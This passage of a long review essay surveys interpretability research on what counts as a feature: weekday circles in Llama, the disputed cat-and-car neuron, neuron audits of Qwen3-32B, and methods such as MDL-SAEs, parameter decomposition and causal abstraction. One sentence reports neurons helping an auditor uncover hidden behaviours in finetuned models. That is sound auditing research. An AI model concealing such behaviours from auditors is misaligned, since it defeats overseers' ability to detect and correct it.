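The researchers gave Llama sentences that combined 22 different hours with the seven days. The hour moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the hour did. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. The researchers then asked Llama to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next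 day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it equally far along a separate direction, from early to late, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Llama therefore seems to represent the time of day along a direction separate from the circle of days.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps in the circle either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the point moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became equally likely, but stayed in line with one of them. Seven directions would behave the same way if the vector's length represented confidence.

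Gupta and colleagues also explain why Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened in layer 28 of 32, where activations translate fairly directly into output probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

If they are right, an SAE with one latent for each weekday hasn't split a single feature into pieces. The result also raises a problem for the definition of Engels and colleagues. Any two of seven exact points lie on a straight line, so those two can be split off from the other five, which makes the feature reducible. With noisy points, reducibility becomes a matter of degree.

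Weekdays may be a special case, though, because there are only seven. The experiments don't apply to the character count, where a head rotates a curve with 150 closely spaced values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. They also caution that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive to changes than others, although the conclusion about time of day doesn't depend on that.

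### Which came first

Experiments did most to show that the assumption that every feature is a single direction was wrong for at least some of the variables models use. SAEs helped, even though they are built on that assumption. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents, and a family of latents with overlapping ranges led Gurnee and colleagues to the counting curve. Both groups had to interpret latents together instead of one at a time, and an agreed definition of a feature might have encouraged this sooner.

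Definitions sometimes came before findings and sometimes after. Researchers knew about circles in small networks before Engels and colleagues defined an irreducible feature, and that definition then guided the search in language models. The circles found there led Olah to separate the two meanings of "linear". Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, started from a task and some latents to follow, and afterwards described what they found in terms of curves.

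The clearest case of a definition guiding the next finding is the method in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun, summer 2026), which assumes that features have several dimensions. The method resembles an SAE, but its latents are grouped into blocks. One version keeps only the few blocks with the largest overall activation on each input, and all the latents in a block switch on or off together. The latents can be negative, so a single block can represent a whole circle.

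Fel and colleagues applied the method to DINOv3, a vision model. They gave each block 16 dimensions, but most blocks effectively used two to four. They conclude that most concepts in such models are multi-dimensional, though they don't regard this as a final answer. But a block can also improve the reconstruction by combining separate features that often occur together, so the number of dimensions may partly reflect the tool, as the number of latents does in an SAE.

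Their result for InceptionV1 is more convincing, because it explains something that researchers had already noticed. Each curve-detecting neuron in this image classifier responds to curves at a particular angle, but some also respond when the curve is rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues found a single block that represents every angle, with one component that repeats after a full turn and another that repeats after half a turn. The neurons that respond twice were responding to the second component. On this account, a curve detector is one slice of a continuous feature, and the neurons divide up the circle of angles much as an SAE does.

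## Whether a neuron has one meaning or several

Researchers adopted SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. But nobody had a standard for when two things that activate a neuron count as unrelated, so researchers judged by looking at examples. In October 2026, one of the people who made the best-known of these judgements retracted it.

### How one neuron became standard evidence

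*Zoom In* (2020) described neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and used it to illustrate polysemanticity. Three years later, Bricken and colleagues cited the same neuron on the Transformer Circuits Thread as a reason to study learned features instead of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* brought the example to general readers, quoting the 2020 description and presenting superposition as the explanation.

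There was other evidence besides the cat and car neuron that a single neuron can have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues had scored neurons in their own language model for interpretability, and most scored very badly. But the cat and car neuron was easy to picture, and it made the problem look like a fact about networks. Chris Olah wrote for Anthropic in July 2024 that, a year earlier, he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem.

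### A V shape

Nick Cammarata, second author on *Zoom In* and now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows to a point, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

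Cammarata had spent thousands of hours on this model and had seen the neuron's grid of images hundreds of times before asking what single thing the images might have in common. Cammarata then noticed the V in about five seconds.

A description can easily fit images one has already seen, so the V interpretation needs other evidence. Round shapes inhibit the neuron, which "cats and cars" doesn't explain. More evidence comes from a fault in the old tools, which Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* explains. To visualise a neuron, researchers had a computer adjust a synthetic picture until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the pictures even when the neuron needed only a shape to fire. Cammarata's team restricted the procedure to follow the activations that real photographs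 produce, and most of these extra details disappeared.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a 30 October revision of the essay that made the claim more exact. The neuron does still detect cats and cars, and the V is what they share. Under both readings, then, largely the same images activate the neuron. The dispute is over whether those images belong together, and looking at more images can't settle it. "Cat or car" is a fair description of the neuron's job if later layers use it mainly to recognise cats and cars, but "V shape" is better if they use it for anything pointed.

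### Cars among the dogs

Cammarata also withdrew the example that had introduced superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread its car signal over a set of dog neurons. According to Leiphone, the team used AI agents to trace gradients through this circuit and cut its connections one at a time. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The synthetic pictures were full of dogs because the training data was. Cars also have symmetrical fronts, so the car signal passes through these neurons on its way to the parts of the network that recognise cars.

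This argument is stronger than the one about the V because it tests a prediction of superposition. If the network had stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination back out. Cammarata reports that none does, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been another reason for pessimism, since researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had designed to help deep networks learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The original architecture still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret when retrained, so better tools alone don't explain the change.

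The team then tried to force superposition by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and training the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons came to cover a broader category rather than a mix of unrelated things. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for particular angles.

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, packed unrelated features together when it lacked room for them all. Its features were unrelated by construction, so there was no broader category that the network could represent instead, whereas curves at different angles share one. The squeezed layer suggests that a network generalises where the data allow it. It is much weaker evidence about arbitrary facts, such as celebrities' birthdays, and a language model has to store many of these.

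### Recursive generalization

Many neurons respond to a strange assortment of things. Cammarata attributes this to recursive generalization rather than arbitrary packing. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds others during training, each resembling something it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives a longer example from vision, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to detect yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

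Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would be right to call that neuron polysemantic by the usual definition. According to recursive generalization, the meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. Superposition instead puts two things in one neuron because they rarely occur together, so you can infer almost nothing about one from the other. If recursive generalization is correct, a researcher can learn something from the grouping and doesn't have to untangle the network before studying it.

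A chain of resemblances can connect almost anything to anything, so the hypothesis rules out very little if any chain counts. Watching the neuron during training helps, because the links have to appear one after another. Cammarata did this with the least legible neurons in a retrained InceptionV1, and found each time that they expanded to respond to things similar to those they already responded to. It would also help to know how often people can find an equally plausible chain between two things picked at random.

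In some cases, anyone can check whether the inputs that activate a neuron have something in common, so the answer doesn't depend on taste. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long commentary on the essay, reproduces an example from a frontier language model. A neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, and Cammarata thought this must finally be an arbitrary mixture. But the addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and so did the Bengali text when translated.

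### The audit of Qwen3-32B

To see how common clean neurons are, Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They counted poles, meaning the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activation. Many recent models compute a neuron's activation as a product,

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the vector that enters the MLP block, g and u are learned weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can fire strongly in either direction.

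They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. They report similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata notes that these figures depend on what one views as "one thing". They also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also often fires when the word "boat" is about to come next, which the team's tool at first labeled as an unrelated function. In small samples, the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97% when only strong activations were counted.

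The answer also depends on whether researchers treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. If they do, a neuron that means one thing when positive and something quite different when negative counts as two poles with one meaning each, though in 2020 it would have been a good example of polysemanticity.

Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. According to the essay, little in interpretability depends on what counts as one thing. That may be true for someone who wants to study neurons one by one, but the 90% figure that newspapers repeated has no meaning until somebody decides what counts as one thing.

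### From 1.7% to 90%

Many reports compare the 90% with a figure from 2023. That year Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, which is also about 1.7%.

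The test of GPT-4's explanations is demanding because each one has to account for how strongly the neuron fires as well as for its topic. A neuron with one clear meaning can fail if GPT-4 described it slightly inaccurately, or if its many weak activations follow no pattern that can be described in a sentence. The 2026 audit tested whether a pole has one main function, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, as thezvi points out.

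Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons now seem to have just one main meaning. Newer models being cleaner therefore can't explain the whole increase. Better tools and an easier standard remain possible explanations, and the published figures can't separate them. Someone could do so by scoring today's explanations of those 500 neurons with the 2023 measure.

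Researchers using other standards had already reached different answers. In 2022, Anthropic tested a modified language model architecture and counted the neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about the neuron's meaning. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that 35% of neurons met this standard in the ordinary architecture and 60% in the modified one.

| What researchers examined | Standard | Share that passed |
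| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons in an ordinary transformer, 2022 | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% |
| Neurons of GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-4's explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Poles of Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job | About 90% |

The fall from 35% to 1.7% between 2022 and 2023 doesn't mean that neurons became harder to interpret, and the rise that followed should be read with the same caution.

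Tools for describing neurons did improve. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, written cheaply by an explainer model with only 8 billion parameters. On automated measures, these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's, though even an expert's description can miss what a neuron does.

### Defining a neuron by its role

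Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what one chooses to call a single concept, so they mainly study the neuron's computational role. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later parts of the network used the result. They then group firings with similar circuits into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

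This criterion is based on the network rather than on a reader's sense of what goes together, but it still requires someone to judge how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some neurons were polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for Tornado, though a determined reader could still unify the two because both words end in "ado".

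Tigges and colleagues also tested how much weak activations matter. In their mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on every token, the model's loss in predicting text rose by 2.9%. This partly answers the worry about where to draw the line, because it gives a reason to describe a neuron by its strong activations. But a small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability, as it did with OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4.

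AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues then tested whether another model could use a description to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, and it did so with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that says "ships" for the Titanic neuron would do well against it and fail only against other passages about ships.

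The simulation test is harder. It switches off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then measures how much of the damage is undone by putting back activations that a judge model guessed from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fired strongly, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that the researchers considered restorable. The agents could also write texts that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do without knowing what the neuron responds to.

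Before Goodfire returned to neurons in language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and had used the neurons to trace circuits. The research group Transluce first released this work in November 2025. It attracted far less attention, perhaps because the researchers didn't claim in the title that a famous problem had gone away.

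### What a neuron writes

One can also judge a neuron by its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, did this on 23 November for Anthropic, where Shone was in a fellowship programme for researchers. A neuron has only one way to affect the rest of the model. It adds

a · w

to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a fixed vector of weights. It may fire on a hundred kinds of text, but it always writes along the same line.

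In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). The neuron's automatically generated description, released by Choi and colleagues, doesn't mention John because it covers only what makes the neuron fire.

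Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This is a third standard, which is easier to meet than "fires on related things". The saint and the software are hardly one concept, but the neuron writes the single word they share. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

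*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, tested whether this helps with practical work. They picked neurons using descriptions and outputs, with no further training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also usually done worse than trained classifiers, and unlike neurons, they have to be trained. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

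Superposition can still occur in language models. A model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors the neurons write to it have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this compression happens in the residual stream and not among the neurons, because the residual stream needs the room more and superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If that is right, a neuron can have a single meaning even though the vectors passed between neurons overlap, and people who study the residual stream will still need to analyze it in terms of directions.

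### Counting neurons across 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity result came from a single model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in the other families too, though by very different amounts.

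| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% doesn't count the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. When the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together works better and needs 12%.

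The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only certain kinds of token to an expert, the neurons there will respond to few kinds, even if they would have responded to others too. In two other models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

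The title claims more than the measurements support. The measurements show how many neurons a model uses at once, and all 286,000 could still have one clear meaning each. The number matters for anyone who hopes to explain a model's behaviour from its neurons, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word. That number grew with every dense family the study examined. A study of the 90% claim itself is under way.

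### Objections and replies

One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were mostly calmer, and three of them objected in public.

According to *Media Monitor (2026)*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. "Hunch" was reasonable in October, when the evidence for language models was a preliminary audit, and Cammarata had also called the essay a working hypothesis. The word has fitted less well since November, because Tigges and colleagues stated criteria and measured neurons against them.

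Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because someone can name every part of a system without being able to explain its behavior. But 0.01%, like 90%, depends on a unit of understanding that nobody has defined.

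Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda finds the essay's idea of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. This objection bears most directly on the missing definition. Cammarata can reply that it matters little whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning or two, as long as the grouping isn't arbitrary. That is a good reply about superposition, but it doesn't support the 90% figure, which depends on counting jobs.

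Nanda also worries that researchers may know some of what a neuron does without knowing all of it, and that neurons may do something in combination that none of them suggests alone. Cammarata concedes that the importance of combinations is an open question, and that some readers have taken the claims too far. But the essay argues that understanding compounds, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword, so mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for something vague like deception. Cammarata calls the strongest version of this argument highly speculative, and no language model has yet been mapped in full to test it.

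### A standard in 2020, or better tools

A stated standard for "one concept" might have saved the field six years. Tools weren't the main obstacle for the cat and car neuron, since the images that showed the V had been available from the start. Researchers lacked the habit of looking for one description before reporting two.

But the effect of an agreed definition would have depended on which one the field chose. If researchers had agreed in 2020 that a feature is something with an ordinary name, cats and cars would have been two features by definition, and the mistake would have been built into the standard. The provisional definition from Elhage and colleagues, a property to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron, might have led to the same result. Cammarata found that networks with more room split broad neurons into specific ones, so a bigger InceptionV1 might well have had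 separate neurons for pointed cats and pointed cars.

A standard based on computational role would have done better, at least for the circuit of cars and dogs. Researchers in 2020 were already tracing InceptionV1's connections by hand. If they had stated that superposition requires a later neuron to read the car signal back out, someone could have looked for that neuron and perhaps found that it wasn't there. They only had to say what would count against their explanation of this one circuit, which they could have done without defining a feature in general.

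In language models, the tools probably had to come before the definition. Applying the standard of Tigges and colleagues requires both reliable circuit-tracing methods and agents that can run experiments on large numbers of neurons. Neither existed in 2023, so researchers couldn't have used the right definition even if they'd had it. They also had a reason to expect superposition without relying on evidence from any particular neuron, because Elhage and colleagues had produced it in a toy network.

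So the field would probably have built SAEs even with a stated standard, but the standard might have kept neurons in use as a baseline. Bricken and colleagues did compare the two in 2023, but later work on much larger models mostly compared SAEs with other SAEs, and it was late 2025 before Arora and colleagues showed that neurons were just as sparse.

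## What work that began from a definition has achieved

If the missing definition was the main obstacle, researchers who started from an explicit one should have done better than those who didn't. Four lines of work allow a rough test of this. In the first, researchers look for the shortest description of a model's activations; in the second, for parts that add up to its weights; in the third, for an algorithm that responds to interventions as the network does; and in the fourth, for SAEs that avoid one specific fault.

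### The shortest description

The case for using description length starts from a mismatch between how SAEs are trained and how people read them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations with few active latents. People then treat the labels of the active latents as the explanation of the activation vector. That makes sense only if there is one right set of latents, which accuracy and sparsity don't guarantee.

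Suppose a dictionary contains the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. The same vector then has two descriptions:

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents, so they are equally good by an SAE's own standards, but a reader would find different labels in each. The encoder will output one of the two, but another encoder for the same dictionary might output the other. Three latents in a public SAE for Gemma 2 nearly have this relationship. The labels on one side are all about symbols, while the other side includes a label about expressing inability.

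The proposed remedy, the MDL-SAE (for "minimum description length"), replaces sparsity with the number of bits needed to write the activations down. A value with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so unusual values take more. Suppose α is 3, and that when f₁ is active its strength is about 1 a quarter of the time and about 4 one time in 64. The entry for f₁ then takes 2 bits in the first description and 6 in the second, which breaks the tie in favor of the first if the other entries take the same number of bits. The number of bits also grows with the size of the dictionary. Naming one latent out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and naming one out of a million takes about 20, so splitting a latent into many now carries a penalty.

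The example from Gemma is less convincing than the algebra. In that example α was only 0.01, so f₂ and f₃ would point in almost the same direction if the relationship were exact. Their labels should then be similar, and the conflict between them looks more like bad labelling than two good explanations. Even the proposal's supporters expected it to change little for people who use existing SAEs.

A more serious problem is that the shortest description of the activations may not describe the network. If the four kinds of egg and cube are equally common, describing a picture takes 2 bits, whether one gives the colour and shape separately, at 1 bit each, or names one of the four kinds. But suppose 45% of the pictures show red cubes, 45% show blue eggs, and the other two kinds make up 5% each. Giving colour and shape separately still takes 2 bits, while naming the kind now takes about 1.47 bits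 on average. Over enough pictures, this saving exceeds the extra bits needed for a longer dictionary. The shortest description then has four features, even if the network's weights still use colour and shape.

### Parts of the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the same principle to a network's weights. They define its mechanisms as a set of components with three properties:

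- The components add up to the network's actual weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible to produce its output on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible, so it involves few directions and few layers.

For example, a network might use many neurons across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. The researchers would still count this as one mechanism if one set of weight changes could remove the fact without affecting any input that doesn't use it.

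They then suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This avoids the problems with the definitions from 2022. "Cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination, and nobody has to understand the property or imagine a larger network. For the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1, one would ask whether the network handles both with the same mechanism, without deciding whether a V shape is a single concept.

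The definition should also prevent feature splitting. An SAE can add a latent for "the" in physics text whenever this lowers its loss, but components of the weights must sum to the original weights, so adding one means taking something away from the others.

The first tests used toy networks in which the researchers could work out the expected mechanisms beforehand. In a version of the superposition model with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but were about 6% too small. In a network that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another component's function. The method needed a lot of compute because every component was as large as the whole network. The researchers also had to guess how many components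 would be active at once.

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, fixed much of this by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. A second network learns to predict each piece's importance on a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies every piece by a random number between its g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A piece therefore has an importance of zero only if weakening it by any amount, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, leaves the output unchanged. The combinations matter because two pieces may cancel each other out, in which case removing only one would change the output, so both count as important even though removing both would have no effect.

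This method recovered the expected mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones. In spring 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended it to a real but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Removing random combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces will usually miss the most damaging combinations, so the new version also searches for the one whose removal does the most harm. Of the 38,912 pieces available, it used about 10,000, and it needed about 205 for a typical token.

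The method largely avoided splitting. Four versions were trained, the largest with eight times as many available parts as the smallest, and each used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, so the number used barely depended on the size chosen. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their latents even when given more.

But the pieces changed from run to run. When only the random seed differed, a piece and its closest counterpart had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoder latents. Part of this gap arises because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the similarity of their reading directions multiplied by that of their writing directions, and each of those was about 0.5. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as the pieces were, also reached only 0.35 to 0.44. Still, the definition determined roughly how many parts the model has, but not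 which parts they are. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions.

The pieces also don't fully satisfy the definition. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the outputs had a KL divergence (a standard measure of difference) of 0.83 from the original model's. After 320 steps it was 40, by which point the model was no longer doing anything like its job. The researchers acknowledge that some sets of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal. They don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because a thorough enough search can exploit tiny effects that are irrelevant in practice, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, although simplicity is part of the definition.

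The test an explanation must pass affects how short it can be. To explain why the model closes an angle bracket, the researchers found a graph of 14 pieces that gives the right answer when every other piece is turned off. The graph fails completely when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to leave on. For a slightly shorter prompt, the researchers selected a graph against such an adversary, and it had 162 pieces.

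The pieces revealed computation spread over several attention heads, which has been hard to find with methods based on activations. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as the unit to study. In this model, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights produced the behaviour across several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect.

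The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing what one piece writes so that the model would complete any emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked and had fewer side effects on ordinary text than fine-tuning on 10 examples, but fine-tuning on 947 examples beat it. The researchers say they picked a task that suited their method.

The web forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. A commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for this kind of explanation, though small ones might be. By September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) had applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which is over a hundred times larger than the model in the earlier paper. Cao and colleagues think weights can be decomposed in more than one way unless something else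 constrains the decomposition, so they tie each component to the activation features that it reads or writes. This may well make the results more stable, but it brings back the question of which activation features to use.

### When an algorithm describes a network

In causal abstraction, a researcher first proposes an algorithm, drawn as a graph of variables, and then tests whether the network implements it. A feature is one of these variables, with rules for how the input sets its value and how that value affects the output.

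The test swaps values between two inputs. For the eggs and cubes, take a blue egg as the base and a red cube as the source. If the algorithm has a colour variable, giving the base the source's colour should change the answer to "red egg". The researcher then makes the matching swap inside the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs:

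y_network(source → base) = y_algorithm(source → base)

An algorithm with a single variable for the kind of object would also pass, since it correctly predicts that swapping that variable gives "red cube". But the algorithm with separate variables for colour and shape must also correctly predict what happens when only one of them changes. Testing these predictions is an improvement on only checking that a manipulation has a sensible effect.

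To make the matching swap, researchers have to know where in the network the variable is. They look for it with an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, one or more of which should hold the variable. The most common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation, but the definition also allows other invertible maps, including nonlinear ones.

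Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the definition is trivial without such a limit. If φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network implements every algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough map can therefore identify the input from its activations and compute the values the algorithm would assign, even if the network doesn't compute them itself.

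They also showed this in practice on a task of completing sentences about Mary and John. Language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps when the map φ was flexible enough. As models trained, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. The evidence that a network implements an algorithm therefore depends partly on how simple the map is, and the definition doesn't include a threshold for simplicity.

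The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which amounts to assuming the linear representation hypothesis. In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that this isn't safe either. They imagine a model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Somewhere in a layer it also has a neuron that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and nothing reads this neuron. Call its direction g and the direction that controls the verb n, and suppose a linear map picks out the direction halfway between them:

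d = (g + n)/√2

If the base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is the same sentence with "woman", the two differ by 2/√2, or √2, along d. Swapping that coordinate adds √2 · d = g + n to the base, which changes the unused neuron and also pushes the verb towards the plural. The test would then support an algorithm in which "woman" takes a plural verb, although the model does not use that algorithm.

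Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find such "parasite features" in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The models normally use the directions involved, unlike the dormant pathways behind an earlier illusion of this type. They conclude that a feature must pass the test to be faithful to the network, but that passing isn't enough to show it is faithful.

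Causal abstraction has still produced specific findings about large models. It is part of the method in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which found that Llama answers questions about days of the week with base-10 addition. The work on parasite features means that a high score on swaps needs support from other evidence, such as a check that the rest of the network uses the variable in normal operation, but it doesn't show that the Llama finding is wrong.

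### Modular addition

Modular addition shows how much a definition helps when everything else about a problem is known. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Researchers can run every possible input and inspect every weight. They also defined features from the start, as the variables in the network's algorithm.

The network represents each number as an angle, ωa or ωb, where ω is a multiple of 2π/p. To score a possible answer c, it needs something like cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. School trigonometry suggests how to get there:

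cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

This is why the first two of the three accounts had the MLP block multiplying sines and cosines. In the third, the block doesn't need to form the products at all. Write θ for ω(a + b) and γ for ωc. In simplified form, the block approximates this integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ)

Each neuron handles one value of φ, and the sum of the neurons approximates the integral, as the sum of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. A neuron can compute cos(θ/2 + φ), apart from a factor that depends on a − b, by adding a cosine of a to a cosine of b.

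The list of features depends on which account is used. If the block multiplies, the products are variables in the algorithm. If it integrates, there may be no products, and each neuron holds one sample of a curve, which means little by itself. All three accounts have the same quantities entering and leaving the block, so swapping the angles of a, b and their sum between inputs wouldn't have distinguished them. Researchers had to study how the individual neurons fit together. Defining a feature as "a variable in the network's algorithm" specified what to look for but gave them no way to recognise it, even in a network this small.

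### Curing one fault at a time

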